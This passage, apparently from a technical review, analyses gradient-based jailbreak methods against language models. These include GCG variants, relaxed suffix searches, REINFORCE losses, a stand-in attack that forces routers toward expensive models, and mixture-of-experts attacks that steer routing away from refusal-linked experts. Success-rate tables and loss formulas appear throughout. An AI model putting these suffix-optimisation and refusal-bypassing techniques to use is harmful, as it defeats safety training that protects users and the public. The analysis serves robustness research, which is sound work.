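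Real models leave a lot of room for such solutions. A suffix of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 contains about 300 bits of information, while a suffix of 20 free embeddings with 4,096 numbers each, as in Chameleon 7B, has 81,920 adjustable numbers. Most settings of those numbers are far from any real text, and the original loss does not favour the ones that are close.

The errors also add up across positions. If rounding had a 90% chance of being harmless at each position, independently of the others, it would be harmless at all 20 positions only 12% of the time. In practice the positions interact, so replacing one mixture with a token can change which values work at the others. The rounded tokens may change again when the attacker turns them into text, if the tokenizer splits that text differently.

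Cakar and colleagues call this loss of performance the projection gap. Their Soft-GCG, the method behind the Gemma 3 results discussed earlier, uses the Gumbel-softmax and gradually lowers the temperature during the search, so that each mixture is close to a single token before the final rounding. They had expected to need ordinary GCG at the end to recover the lost performance. But when they split a fixed number of steps between the two methods, giving more steps to Soft-GCG produced better results, which suggests that lowering the temperature gradually had removed most of the gap. That test used 25 requests for the search and 10 for the evaluation.

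Soft-GCG took about 2.5 minutes on Llama 2 7B, compared with 81 minutes for GCG on the same hardware. Cakar and colleagues report this as a 33-fold speed-up, along with a higher success rate. The speed-up is plausible because the method doesn't test hundreds of candidates per step. The higher success rate is less certain because they produced only one suffix per configuration in the main runs and again counted successes with a list of refusal phrases.

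Geisler and colleagues used a different relaxation, projected gradient descent (PGD), and a better way to measure progress. PGD keeps the weights at each position between 0 and 1, makes them add up to 1, and limits how widely they can spread. After every step, it also picks the token with the largest weight at each position, converts the result to text and back, and computes the loss on the resulting tokens. The attacker keeps the best of these real suffixes, so a mixture with a low loss doesn't count as progress if the real suffix it produces has a high loss.

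With the usual target phrase, PGD succeeded on 57% of 200 HarmBench requests on Llama 3 8B, compared with 35% for GCG. On Llama 2 7B, PGD succeeded on 17% and GCG on 32%, and on three other models the two methods were within nine percentage points. These results show that the failures of GBDA and PEZ in 2023 were not a general limit on relaxed searches. They don't show that relaxation is the better approach, because PGD could change 50 tokens and GCG only 20.

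### Learning from sampled answers

Relaxing the suffix doesn't solve the problem of sampled text. If a step is random but its randomness doesn't depend on the input, an attacker can average the gradient over several random draws, as Athalye and colleagues did against randomised defences. But when a model samples its answer, the suffix changes the probability of each possible answer, and an average of gradients for fixed answers leaves that change out.

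The score-function estimator, also known as REINFORCE, includes it. Let R(y) be a reward for answer y, such as a judge's estimate that the answer is harmful. The expected reward is Σ p(y | x) R(y) over all possible answers. Its gradient is Σ R(y) ∇p(y | x), and because ∇p = p ∇log p,

∇E[R(y)] = E[R(y) ∇log p(y | x)].

The right-hand side is an average over the model's answers, so the attacker can estimate it by sampling answers. The judge doesn't have to be differentiable, because the estimate uses only the value of R(y).

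With true samples, the estimate is correct on average but can vary widely from one sample to the next. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer with probability p = 0.01, and a parameter θ controls this probability through p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). If the reward is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the true slope is p(1 − p) = 0.0099. On average, 99 of every 100 samples give an estimate of 0 and the other gives 0.99. Averaging about 100 samples only brings the typical error down to the size of the slope. The same problem arises at the start of an attack on a safety-trained model, because nearly all its answers are refusals.

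Subtracting a baseline from the reward reduces the variance without changing the average. Geisler and colleagues compare each answer's reward with the mean reward of the other answers in the sample, which gives the loss

L(x) = −Σᵢ (Rᵢ − mean of the other rewards) × log p(yᵢ | x).

If two answers have rewards of 1 and 0, their weights are +1 and −1, so the search makes the first answer more likely and the second less likely. The usual loss is the special case of a single fixed answer, the target phrase, with a reward of 1. If all the rewards were equal, the weights would be zero, so Geisler and colleagues add a small constant to the baseline to make the search move away from the answers when all of them are refusals.

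Geisler and colleagues use at most four answers per step: the usual target phrase, one random answer, the model's most likely answer, and the most likely harmful answer that the search has found so far. Three of these are not random draws from the model, so the estimate is no longer correct on average. They accept this bias to save the compute that many samples would take. On Llama 3, the success rate stayed near 35% when they added a random answer to the target phrase. It rose to 56% when they included the harmful answer from the search and to 73% when they also included the most likely answer, so most of the gain came from answers that bias the estimate.

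The rest of GCG is unchanged, because the estimator handles the sampled answer, not the discrete suffix. Generating a new answer for each of 512 candidate suffixes would take far too long, so the search reuses the same answers and rewards within a step and computes how each candidate changes the answers' probabilities. The table gives the success rates on 200 HarmBench requests.

| Model | GCG, target phrase | GCG, REINFORCE | PGD, target phrase | PGD, REINFORCE |
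|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57% | 88% | 56% | 82% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% | 54% | 84% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% | 17% | 22% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% | 57% | 69% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% | 87% | 94% |

The gains are large, though the GCG version used the same judge for the reward and for the final score. A search that optimises a judge's score can find answers the judge scores wrongly, and success rates based on that judge won't show the error. Geisler and colleagues checked randomly chosen examples and saw no systematic problem. A GCG step took 9.4 times as much computing time on average with the new loss, but on Llama 3 the attack still outperformed standard GCG for most amounts of total computing time.

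They also attacked a version of Llama 3 with circuit breakers, a form of training that disrupts the model's internal activations when it begins to produce harmful text. The success rate rose from 2% to 23%. The 50% in the paper's abstract covers only requests on which the attack had already succeeded against the undefended model, and those searches started from the harmful answers that model had given.

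In a further experiment on 50 requests, Geisler and colleagues chose GCG's candidates on Llama 3 either at random, with the gradient of the usual loss, or with the REINFORCE gradient, and then selected among them with either loss. Random candidates did worst under both selection losses, so the gradient does help on this model. But random candidates selected with the REINFORCE loss did much better than standard GCG, and the gradient of the usual loss was good enough when selection used the REINFORCE loss. The advantage of REINFORCE therefore comes mainly from a better exact test of the candidates, and less from a better gradient.

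The formula would also apply to a reasoning model, with y standing for the reasoning and the answer together, but it would take much more computation. Geisler and colleagues cut answers off at 128 tokens during the search, whereas the models that Si and colleagues attacked often reasoned for several hundred tokens even without a suffix. The attacker could instead relax the generated text as well, so that the gradient runs from the judge back through a mixture of possible answers. Geisler and colleagues cite 2024 work by Wichers and colleagues that did this, but the method needs a judge that the attacker can differentiate.

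### A trained stand-in for a hidden router

All of these methods require gradients from at least part of the target. If the attacker can see only the target's decisions, one option is to train a stand-in. The attacker sends Q queries, records each decision dᵢ, and adjusts the stand-in's parameters θ to minimise

−(1/Q) Σᵢ log pθ(dᵢ | qᵢ),

where pθ is the probability that the stand-in gives to the target's actual decision. The attacker can then run GCG on the stand-in and try the suffix on the target.

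A stand-in that makes the same decisions as the target may still have different slopes. The functions f(x) = 0 and h(x) = sin(πx) are equal at every whole number, but at x = 0 the first has a slope of 0 and the second a slope of π. So a stand-in could match the target on every training query and still direct the search badly.

Tang and colleagues try to reduce this risk by combining several stand-ins. Their attack, Route to Rome, searches for one suffix that makes a router send any query to an expensive model. The stand-in is a weighted combination of existing open-source routers and a small new one, trained on 120 queries to the target. When the target was one of the open-source routers, they removed it from the combination. They also rescaled each router's gradients so that none would dominate the sum.

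The table gives the share of queries that went to expensive models, averaged over six datasets, three of which were not used in the training or the search. The middle column shows the effect of adding only "Let's think step by step".

| Target router | No suffix | "Let's think step by step" | Route to Rome suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| RouteLLM-BERT | 40% | 52% | 89% |
| GraphRouter | 64% | 65% | 87% |
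| P2L | 67% | 74% | 74% |
| RouterDC | 72% | 79% | 94% |
| RouteLLM-MF | 56% | 54% | 95% |
| OpenRouter | 27% | 42% | 74% |

The paper calls these shares attack success rates, but they include queries that would have gone to an expensive model anyway, so the increase over the first column is a better measure. That increase ranges from 7 percentage points on P2L, where the plain English phrase does just as well, to 49 points on RouteLLM-BERT. The size of the increase on OpenRouter, a commercial service, is uncertain because its results without a suffix varied widely between runs.

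When the stand-in was trained on more queries, it agreed with the target more often and the suffixes worked better. For RouteLLM-BERT, the success rate rose from 58% with 80 queries to 87% with 120. Without gradient rescaling, success on RouteLLM-MF fell from 95% to 49% on the three datasets used in the search. The queries to OpenRouter cost $0.98 in total, and the suffix raised the average price per million tokens by a factor of 2.7 on one dataset and 2.9 on another.

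Tang and colleagues also tried a suffix optimised for OpenRouter on the automatic mode of GPT-5, whose routing decisions are hidden. They asked 50 questions with and without the suffix and had a language model compare the answers. Those with the suffix won 64% of the comparisons. If each question gave one comparison, that is 32 against 18, and chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in fifteen. The answers with the suffix were also more similar to those of GPT-5's slower reasoning mode. Both results are consistent with the suffix changing which model answered, but a suffix can also change the style of an answer without affecting the routing.

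### Choosing a substitute

Bias is the error that remains after averaging over many estimates, and variance is the spread between one estimate and the next.

| Substitute | Bias | Variance | Cost | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-through estimator and BPDA | Depends on how closely the substitute follows the real step | None if the step is deterministic | One forward and one backward pass per step, but often more steps | Weights and gradients |
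| Gumbel-softmax | High at high temperatures, lower as the mixture nears a single token | Rises as the temperature falls | One forward and one backward pass per step, plus tests of the rounded suffix | Weights and gradients |
| REINFORCE | None with true samples; some if the attacker picks the answers | High, especially when successes are rare | Several full answers and judge scores per step | Gradients of the answers' probabilities, but only scores from the judge |
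| Trained stand-in | Depends on how well its slopes match the target's, which the attacker can't check directly | None once trained, but a new set of queries gives a different stand-in | Queries to the target, training, and a search on the stand-in | Outputs of the target only |

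## What expert routing does to the gradient

In most layers of a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, a router sends each token to a few experts and skips the rest. Xu and Belguith (2026) argue in *RouteHijack* that searches such as GCG are "fundamentally limited" on these models because this discrete choice has no useful gradient. The claim can be checked by working out which derivatives remain after routing and by looking at how often plain GCG succeeds on MoE models.

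### How an expert layer works

Each block of a dense model contains a feed-forward network, which processes each token's vector separately. An MoE layer replaces that network with several feed-forward networks, called experts, and adds a router. The attention step is unchanged.

For a token vector x, the router multiplies x by a matrix to get one score sᵢ per expert, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

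pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ).

The layer then runs only the k experts with the highest scores. If T is the set of chosen experts and eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, the layer's output is

y = Σ wᵢ eᵢ(x), summed over the experts in T.

In some models, the weight wᵢ is pᵢ. In others, the layer divides each pᵢ by the total probability of the chosen experts so that the weights add up to 1, which is called renormalisation.

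Mixtral 8x7B, released in December 2023, has eight experts per layer and uses two for each token, so only 12.9 billion of its 46.7 billion parameters are active at a time. DeepSeek-MoE-16B and Qwen1.5-MoE also have shared experts, which process every token whatever the router does:

y = Σ eⱼ(x) over the shared experts + Σ wᵢ eᵢ(x) over the experts in T.

### Which derivatives survive

As long as the chosen set T stays the same, the layer is an ordinary differentiable function. Its derivative has two parts, both summed over the chosen experts:

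∂y/∂x = Σ wᵢ ∂eᵢ/∂x + Σ eᵢ ∂wᵢ/∂x.

One part of the gradient describes how the chosen experts' outputs change, and a second describes how the weight shifts between those experts. Shared experts add a third part that does not depend on the router.

With renormalised weights, the slope of the output with respect to a router score is

∂y/∂sⱼ = wⱼ (eⱼ − y) if expert j is in T, and 0 otherwise.

Raising a chosen expert's score moves the layer's output towards that expert's output, but raising an unchosen expert's score has no effect until it exceeds a chosen expert's score. The forward pass never computes an unchosen expert's output, so the backward pass cannot use it.

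For example, take a layer with four experts, k = 2 and renormalised weights. Real outputs are vectors, but single numbers are enough here.

| Expert | Router score | Output | Weight | Slope of y with respect to the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.27 | −0.10 |
| 3 | 0.9 | −2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The layer's output is 0.73 × 1.0 + 0.27 × 0.5, or about 0.87. If the third score rises from 0.9 to 1.01, expert 3 replaces expert 2, and the output drops to 0.73 × 1.0 + 0.27 × (−2.0), or about 0.19. The slope with respect to the third score is zero until the switch.

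Suppose an attacker wants the output to be as low as possible. With experts 1 and 2 in use, no change to their scores can bring it below 0.5, because the output is a weighted average of 1.0 and 0.5. Switching from expert 2 to expert 3 brings it far below that, but the gradient before the switch doesn't reflect this. After the switch, the slope with respect to expert 3's score is −0.59, which correctly indicates that raising the score further would lower the output. The slope with respect to expert 2's score is now zero.

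At the switch, the output jumps by the weight times the difference between the two experts' outputs, 0.27 × (−2.0 − 0.5), or about −0.67. If experts 2 and 3 had similar outputs, the switch and the missing slope would hardly matter.

If k = 1, renormalisation gives the only chosen expert a weight of 1 whatever its score. That weight therefore has zero slope with respect to every score, so the gradient passes only through the chosen expert.

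### When the weights are not renormalised

If the layer uses the softmax probabilities directly, experts 1 and 2 have weights of 0.57 and 0.21, and the output is 0.68. Raising the score of an unchosen expert now has an effect before any switch, because it takes probability away from the chosen ones. The slope for such an expert is

∂y/∂sⱼ = −pⱼ y,

which is −0.13 for expert 3. This slope is no longer zero, but it still contains no information about expert 3, since eⱼ does not appear in the formula.

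When the third score rises to 1.01, the linear estimate of the change in output is −0.014, but the output actually falls by 0.53, to 0.14. The estimate has the right sign only by luck. If expert 3's output were +2.0 instead of −2.0, the slope would still be −0.13, but the switch would raise the output to 0.97.

An attacker with the model's weights could get the missing information from a surrogate gradient, computed by running every expert and weighting each output by pᵢ. In the example, the surrogate's slope for the third score is −0.44 when expert 3's output is −2.0 and +0.18 when it is +2.0, so the sign is right in both cases. This takes more computation, since a layer with 128 experts would have to run all of them instead of eight.

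### From a router score to a token swap

For each token, Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, selects 8 of 128 experts in each of its 48 layers. Each selection can be made in 1.4 trillion ways, and a 20-token suffix requires 960 selections. The loss is therefore smooth within regions and jumps between them, and a gradient describes only the region that contains the current suffix.

*MISROUTER* (Fei, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that an MoE model with fixed routing behaves like a fixed subnetwork, which GCG can attack in the usual way. But the paper sees a difficulty in that routing depends on the input and can change during the search.

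The choice of experts probably changes at almost every token swap. Replacing a token replaces its whole embedding, so the router is likely to pick different experts for the new token in at least some layers. Attention then spreads the change to later tokens, which may also go to different experts. GCG's gradient thus predicts the effect of a new token partly from experts that will never process it.

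This error adds to the one the linear estimate already makes on dense models. Like any gradient error, it affects only the shortlist, because GCG's exact tests run the real routing for every candidate.

Developers train MoE models using the gradient through the router, so it is clearly useful for some purposes. But missing gradients are a problem in training too, because an expert that is never chosen has no gradient to improve it. Puigcerver, Jenatton and colleagues (2022) note in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts* that routers tend to settle on very few experts unless the training loss includes extra terms. Developers therefore add a load-balancing loss, which rewards the router for spreading tokens evenly. Training also tolerates missing gradients better than a suffix search does, since it changes the weights in tiny steps and averages over many examples.

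### Plain GCG on open MoE models

Both 2026 studies propose new attacks that also target the router, and compare them with plain GCG. The table shows plain GCG's success rate, with the rate for the same requests without an attack in brackets.

| Model | Experts used per token | StrongREJECT, Xu and Belguith | StrongREJECT, Fei and colleagues | AdvBench, Fei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 6 of 64, plus 2 shared | 78.6% (19.8%) | 53.3% (13.3%) | 48% (10%) |
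| Mixtral 8x7B | 2 of 8 | 32.3% (14.6%) | 10.0% (1.7%) | 18% (8%) |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 4 of 60, plus 4 shared | 21.1% (4.2%) | 63.3% (5.0%) | 76% (0%) |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 2 of 16 | 6.2% (3.2%) | 46.7% (0.0%) | 44% (0%) |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 8 of 64, plus 1 shared | 8.0% (2.6%) | not tested | not tested |
| Pangu-Pro-MoE | 8 of 64, plus 4 shared | 7.4% (5.2%) | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 0.0% (0.0%) | 0.0% (0.0%) | 0% (0%) |
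| GPT-OSS-20B | 4 of 32 | not tested | 0.0% (0.0%) | 0% (0%) |

In Xu and Belguith's tests, GCG raised the average success rate over seven models from 7.1% to 21.9%. DeepSeek-MoE-16B accounts for more than half of the increase, and the average with GCG over the other six models is 12.5%. These low rates make the claim of a fundamental limit seem plausible.

Every model in the table uses top-k routing, yet GCG's success rate ranges from 0% to 78.6%. If routing blocked the search, GCG should have failed on DeepSeek-MoE-16B too. The results don't rule out that routing makes the search slower or less reliable.

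Xu and Belguith also tracked the loss during the search, averaged over the seven models. After 100 steps, the loss had fallen to 41.7% of its starting value and the success rate was 8.1%. After 300 steps, the loss was at 29.1% and the success rate was 14.5%. When the search ended after 500 steps, the loss was at 4.5% and the success rate was 21.9%.

The search was not stuck, since it lowered the loss to an average of 4.5% of its starting value. If this is a plain average of the seven models' ratios, no model's loss can have ended above 31.5% of its starting value, because a loss can't be negative. In that case, the target phrase must have become much more likely even on Qwen3-30B-A3B, where no attack succeeded. The success rate also rose by 3.7 percentage points over the last 100 steps, so a longer search might have done better.

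Zhu and colleagues also found low loss alongside a low success rate on dense models, so routing need not be the cause of this mismatch. Xu and Belguith describe similar failures on MoE models, including answers that begin with the target phrase and then turn into a refusal. They also saw nonsensical output, which they attribute to conflicting gradients that destabilise the routing, but they report no experiment that separates this cause from others, such as the effect of a string of odd tokens on any model.

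The falling loss alone does not show how useful the gradient remains under expert routing. To measure that, the 2026 studies would also have had to run the search with random candidates, as Geisler and colleagues did on a dense model.

Fei and colleagues tested whether suffixes found by GCG also work on other versions of the same model. They ran the search on six base models and tried the suffixes on versions that others had fine-tuned for tasks such as mathematics or coding. On AdvBench, the success rate fell from 48% on the original DeepSeek model to 46% on the fine-tuned one. It stayed at 18% for Mixtral and fell from 44% to 32% for Phi-3.5-MoE. For Qwen1.5-MoE it fell from 76% to 74%, but the fine-tuned version also answered 32% of the requests without any attack. These attacks evidently do not depend on routing patterns that a little fine-tuning would destroy.

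On six commercial services, most from the same developers as the source models, GCG succeeded on at most 1.7% of requests. This is weak evidence about the effect of routing, because suffixes from dense models also often fail to transfer.

### Why the two studies disagree

The studies' headline figures differ most on Qwen1.5-MoE, where GCG scored 21.1% in Xu and Belguith's study and 76% in Fei and colleagues'. Part of the gap comes from the benchmark, because Xu and Belguith used StrongREJECT and the 76% is for AdvBench. On StrongREJECT, Fei and colleagues report 63.3%, which is still 42 points higher.

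Random variation in which requests were tested can't account for that much. Xu and Belguith tested all 313 StrongREJECT requests. Fei and colleagues don't state how many they used, but their rates are consistent with samples of 60 requests from StrongREJECT and 50 from AdvBench. With 60 requests, the margin of error on 63.3% is about 12 percentage points either way.

The judges differ less than the figures might suggest. Judges can disagree simply because they use different thresholds for success. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) used one judge that required a score of at least 3 on a five-point harm scale, and another that required the average of five safety scores, each out of ten, to fall below 5. But both studies here relied mainly on the same classifier, Llama-Guard-3-8B, which labels an answer safe or unsafe. Xu and Belguith added a second classifier and human checks to settle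 unclear cases and remove false positives.

That extra check could matter a good deal. *HarmBench* (2024) tested an earlier version of Llama Guard on harmful answers that belonged to a different request. Llama Guard classified only 72.8% of them correctly, while HarmBench's own classifier got 93.4% right. But the extra check would have had to overturn two of every three successes to bring 63.3% down to 21.1%. That is possible on attacked outputs, where human labellers have rejected an even larger share of another judge's positives.

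But a stricter judge would lower the rates on every model, and Xu and Belguith's rates are higher than the other study's on Mixtral and DeepSeek-MoE-16B. Xu and Belguith also found at least as many harmful answers without an attack as the other study did on four of the five models both tested. A stricter judge may therefore explain part of the gap on Qwen1.5-MoE, but it can't explain the overall pattern.

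A more important difference is probably that Xu and Belguith optimised one universal suffix on 16 requests and then used it on the whole benchmark, whereas Fei and colleagues' own attack runs a new search for each request. Their GCG baseline almost certainly did the same. When they tested their attack on Qwen1.5-MoE with only the usual loss for the target phrase, it scored 76.0% on AdvBench and 63.3% on StrongREJECT. They give the same figures for GCG, so the two rows appear to describe the same runs.

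Separate searches usually succeed more often than universal suffixes. When Xu and Belguith tried both versions of their own attack, the average success rate rose from 69.3% with universal suffixes to 80.7% with separate ones, though they measured the second figure on a sample of only 40 requests per model. That difference is much smaller than 42 points, but universal suffixes for the same model also vary widely in how many requests they work on. Xu and Belguith's 21.1% may reflect one unlucky suffix, and testing it on 313 requests does not average out the variation between suffixes.

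The same explanation fits Phi-3.5-MoE, where the universal suffix scored 6.2% and the separate searches scored 46.7%. It doesn't fit Mixtral or DeepSeek-MoE-16B, where the universal suffix beat the separate searches by 22 and 25 points.

The search budgets may also have differed. If the GCG baseline of Fei and colleagues had the same budget as their own attack, it ran for 500 steps on every request. Xu and Belguith ran their search for 500 steps in total for the whole benchmark. Their description of the setup implies 128 candidates per step, a quarter of the number in the original GCG experiments, although they say in the appendix that the baseline follows the original settings. Having fewer candidates would matter more if routing makes the shortlist worse, because the search then relies more on its exact tests.

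The studies must also differ in something other than the search. Without any attack, Mixtral gave harmful answers to 14.6% of StrongREJECT requests in one study and 1.7% in the other. If the true rate were 14.6%, fewer than one in a thousand random samples of 60 requests would give a rate as low as 1.7%. The studies may have used different system prompts, different ways of sampling answers or an unrepresentative set of requests. Such differences also affect the results under attack, so a gap of 10 or 20 percentage points between the studies is weak evidence about the models.

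### Routing or safety training

Both studies found that GCG failed completely on Qwen3-30B-A3B. On GPT-OSS-20B, it failed completely in Fei and colleagues' tests and rarely succeeded in Tan and colleagues' tests. Routing could explain these low success rates, but so could safety training.

The release dates suggest that training explains the difference in GCG's success rates. GCG's success rate did not exceed 8.0% on any of the table's four models from 2025 (Qwen3-30B-A3B, GPT-OSS-20B, Hunyuan-A13B and Pangu-Pro-MoE), while it ranged from 6.2% to 78.6% on the four from 2023 and 2024. Both groups use top-k routing, but safety training had more time to improve before the newer models were released.

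The share of routed experts a model uses for each token does not predict the success rate. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses 6.3% and Qwen1.5-MoE uses 6.7%, yet in Fei and colleagues' tests the success rate was 0% on Qwen3-30B-A3B and at least 63% on Qwen1.5-MoE. Shared experts, which give the gradient a path around the router, could explain the difference between these two models, since only Qwen1.5-MoE has them, but the pattern does not hold for other models. Hunyuan-A13B and Pangu-Pro-MoE have shared experts and low success rates, and Phi-3.5-MoE has none and reached 46.7%.

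Models with the same architecture can also differ greatly in how readily they refuse. In Xu and Belguith's tests without a suffix, Qwen1.5-MoE gave harmful answers to 4.2% of requests, while a version fine-tuned for coding did so for 88.9%. The original Qwen3-30B-A3B gave them to 6.4%, compared with 0.0% for the July 2025 update that both studies attacked. These figures come from plain requests rather than GCG attacks, but they show how much training can change refusal while the routing design stays the same.

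Low success rates also occur on dense models, such as Gemma 3 12B in Cakar and colleagues' tests, but some comparisons suggest that routing makes a difference. According to *HarmBench*, Mistral AI took no specific safety measures in training either Mixtral 8x7B or its dense model Mistral 7B, though both refuse the most blatant requests. Eddoubi and colleagues' suffixes succeeded on 94% of AdvBench requests on Mistral 7B, but Fei and colleagues reached only 18% on Mixtral. If safety training were the whole explanation, the two rates should be closer. However, Mixtral has more than six times as many parameters, and the two studies used different setups. Xu and Belguith reached 32.3% on a benchmark meant to be harder, which also suggests that a better search would have exceeded 18%.

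Results from the Qwen3 family hint at something similar. On the dense Qwen3 8B, about a quarter of Nguyen and colleagues' GCG attacks succeeded according to the judges that read the whole answer. The 0% rate on Qwen3-30B-A3B is clearly lower, but that model is larger, and the attacks targeted its updated version, which refuses more plain requests than the original.

A proper test would train a dense model and an MoE model on the same data, give them the same safety training, and run the same search on both. None of these language model studies does this. The closest matched comparison is from Puigcerver and colleagues, who studied image classifiers. They compared a vision transformer with a version that replaced every second feed-forward network with 32 experts, of which the router picks two. They trained both versions the same way and attacked them by changing the pixels along the gradient.

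The attacks worked despite the router. As the allowed change to the image grew, errors rose similarly for the MoE model and the smaller dense model, but the MoE model made fewer errors over a wide range of change sizes. It also had a slightly lower error rate on unaltered images (17.8% compared with 19.3%), but needed about 40% more computation per image. A larger dense model, which needed twice the computation of the smaller one, roughly matched the MoE model.

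The smaller number of errors could reflect real robustness rather than routing obstructing the gradient. For a simplified model with linear experts, Puigcerver and colleagues prove that splitting the data among E experts can make the function less sensitive to its input by a factor of up to √E, if each expert's data is distinct enough. An attacker could not overcome that kind of robustness with a better gradient. Puigcerver and colleagues also tried a stronger attack with more steps, and the comparison came out the same way, but that attack also follows the gradient, so it might not reveal an obstruction.

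Many of the attacked images went to different experts than the originals. On a scale from 0 (the chosen experts stayed the same) to 1 (all of them changed), the stronger attack reached about 0.5 in one layer. Since this did not make the MoE model less accurate than the dense one, Puigcerver and colleagues suggest that experts give similar outputs for inputs near the boundary between them. In the example with four experts, experts 2 and 3 would then have nearly equal outputs, so the jump would be small.

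*Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts* (2025), another study of image classifiers, found that the experts were much easier to fool than the router. The models had four experts, each a full image network. Under attack, the experts' accuracy fell below 4% on one dataset and below 30% on another. An attacker who can't change the routing may therefore still succeed by attacking the experts that the router has already chosen, whose gradients are intact.

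These results apply only partly to suffixes. A small change to an image moves a vector slightly across a routing boundary, where the experts on either side may well agree. A token swap can move it far past the boundary, where the experts are more likely to differ. Puigcerver and colleagues infer that they differ there because their MoE model outperforms the dense one. The gradient could therefore lose more information in a suffix search than in an attack on an image. The image classifiers also had no refusal training, so we can't learn from them how routing and safety training interact.

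## Attacks that optimise the router's scores

Plain GCG rarely succeeds on the newer MoE models, and its gradient contains no information about what the unchosen experts would have done. Two attacks from 2026 address this by including the router's scores in the loss. RouteHijack (Xu, Belguith, Joseph Gardiner and Lichao Wu) and Misrouter (Fei and colleagues) search for tokens that move a request away from experts associated with refusing and towards experts associated with answering.

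### A loss on the router's probabilities

The top-k cut has no useful slope, but the router computes a probability for every expert before it makes the cut, and those probabilities change smoothly with the scores. An attacker can therefore define a loss such as

R(x) = Σ cᵢ pᵢ(x), summed over experts and layers,

where pᵢ(x) is the router's probability for expert i and cᵢ is a number the attacker fixes in advance, positive for experts to avoid and negative for experts to use. Misrouter's routing loss has this form, while RouteHijack uses a separate term for each group. The slopes of a softmax are

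∂pᵢ/∂sᵢ = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and ∂pᵢ/∂sⱼ = −pᵢ pⱼ for any other expert j,

and none of them is zero, whether or not the router chooses the expert. In the earlier example with four experts and renormalised weights, the layer's output had a slope of zero with respect to the third score. The third probability is 0.19 and has a slope of 0.19 × 0.81, or about 0.15, so a loss that rewards expert 3 gives the search a direction even while expert 3 is idle.

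Both attacks build on GCG and use this gradient only to shortlist tokens. They then compute the exact loss by running the candidates through the real model, including its top-k routing.

The new gradient still doesn't depend on what expert 3 would output. In the example, the slope is 0.15 whether that output is −2.0 or +2.0. The attacker has to supply that information through the numbers cᵢ, so the method depends on labelling the right experts beforehand. A wrong label sends the search in a useless direction, and the exact test won't reveal the error because it uses the same loss.

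The loss can also fall without changing which experts run. If the first score in the example drops from 2.0 to 1.5, expert 1's probability falls from 0.57 to 0.45, but the layer still chooses experts 1 and 2. The smooth probabilities also remove only one hard choice from the gradient's path. The scores in layer 20 depend on the outputs of the experts chosen in layers 1 to 19, so the gradient from layer 20 back to the suffix misses the unchosen experts in those layers, as it does in plain GCG.

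### How much of refusal sits in particular experts

Both attacks assume that some experts matter much more for refusal than others. The most direct evidence comes from switching experts off. *SAFEx* (2025) reports that disabling 12 of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B lowered its refusal rate on harmful requests by 22%. That is a large effect for 0.2% of the experts, though most refusals remained.

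Fei and colleagues switched off the experts in Qwen1.5-MoE that their final method had labelled. The model then refused only 12% of AdvBench requests and gave harmful answers to 62%. When they used a simpler labelling method, it still refused 92%, so some experts clearly matter for refusal, but identifying them is difficult.

Abilities other than refusal also depend on a minority of experts. Fei and colleagues also disabled the 10% of experts that six models used most for ordinary questions, and average accuracy on five language tests fell from 60.3% to 40.3%. Switching off experts can therefore reduce refusals partly by damaging the model in general, so a fall in the refusal rate is weaker evidence than a rise in coherent harmful answers.

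Running fewer experts per token makes MoE models faster, but *SafeStart* (2026) found that it can also weaken refusal on some models while accuracy on benchmarks stays about the same. Most of this weakening arose in the prompt and the first generated tokens, and running all the experts on those tokens restored refusal. This is consistent with RouteHijack, which targets the router at the last token of the prompt. On DeepSeek-MoE-16B, however, the first generated token did not account for the increase in harmful answers.

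The strongest evidence against a simple version of the premise comes from *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Marbut, Wheeler and Olson, 2026), which studied GPT-OSS-20B, Mixtral 8x7B and the smaller OLMoE. The researchers computed a refusal direction, much as Arditi and colleagues had done for dense models, and subtracted it from the activations. When they took the direction from a whole layer's output, the models gave harmful answers to between 66% and 94% of requests. A direction from a single expert produced 78% of that effect on average when the researchers could pick the expert from any layer, but only 54% when they had to use the same layer and token position as the full method.

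The rest of the refusal signal must bypass the experts, probably through attention. Methods restricted to the experts at the original location achieved 76% of the full effect without a system prompt, but 46% with a system prompt containing safety instructions. Marbut and colleagues suggest that experts hold the refusals learned in training, while attention handles those that come from instructions in the system prompt, but they did not isolate attention to test this.

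They also checked whether the experts that a router favours for harmful requests are the ones that matter for refusal. On GPT-OSS-20B with no system prompt, directions from these experts had an average success rate of 32%, compared with 12% for directions from randomly chosen other experts. On Mixtral and OLMoE they worked no better. With a short safety instruction, directions from the randomly chosen experts in Mixtral did considerably better, at 21% compared with 4%.

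One reason may be that routers respond mainly to subject matter. *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (2026) cites earlier work that found routing in safety-trained MoE models depends largely on topic. An expert that handles many harmful requests might simply specialise in chemistry. According to the same paper, nobody had measured how much the experts and attention each contribute to refusal.

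Xu and Belguith label experts differently from Marbut and colleagues. They report that using labels from prompts alone reduced RouteHijack's average success rate from 69.3% to 30.5%, so the two studies agree that the obvious labels are poor. Xu and Belguith also write that refusal is located in "a small subset of experts". But average success fell to 17.0% when they halved the share of experts that the attack targeted, which is hard to reconcile with that description. The attack evidently has to influence many more experts than the dozen in *SAFEx*.

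### RouteHijack and its missing test

RouteHijack's loss has three terms and does not use a target phrase. The first term lowers the probability of the experts associated with refusal at the last token of the prompt. The second raises the probability of those associated with harmful answers, up to a limit. The third, which does not involve routing, penalises common refusal words in the first few tokens of the answer.

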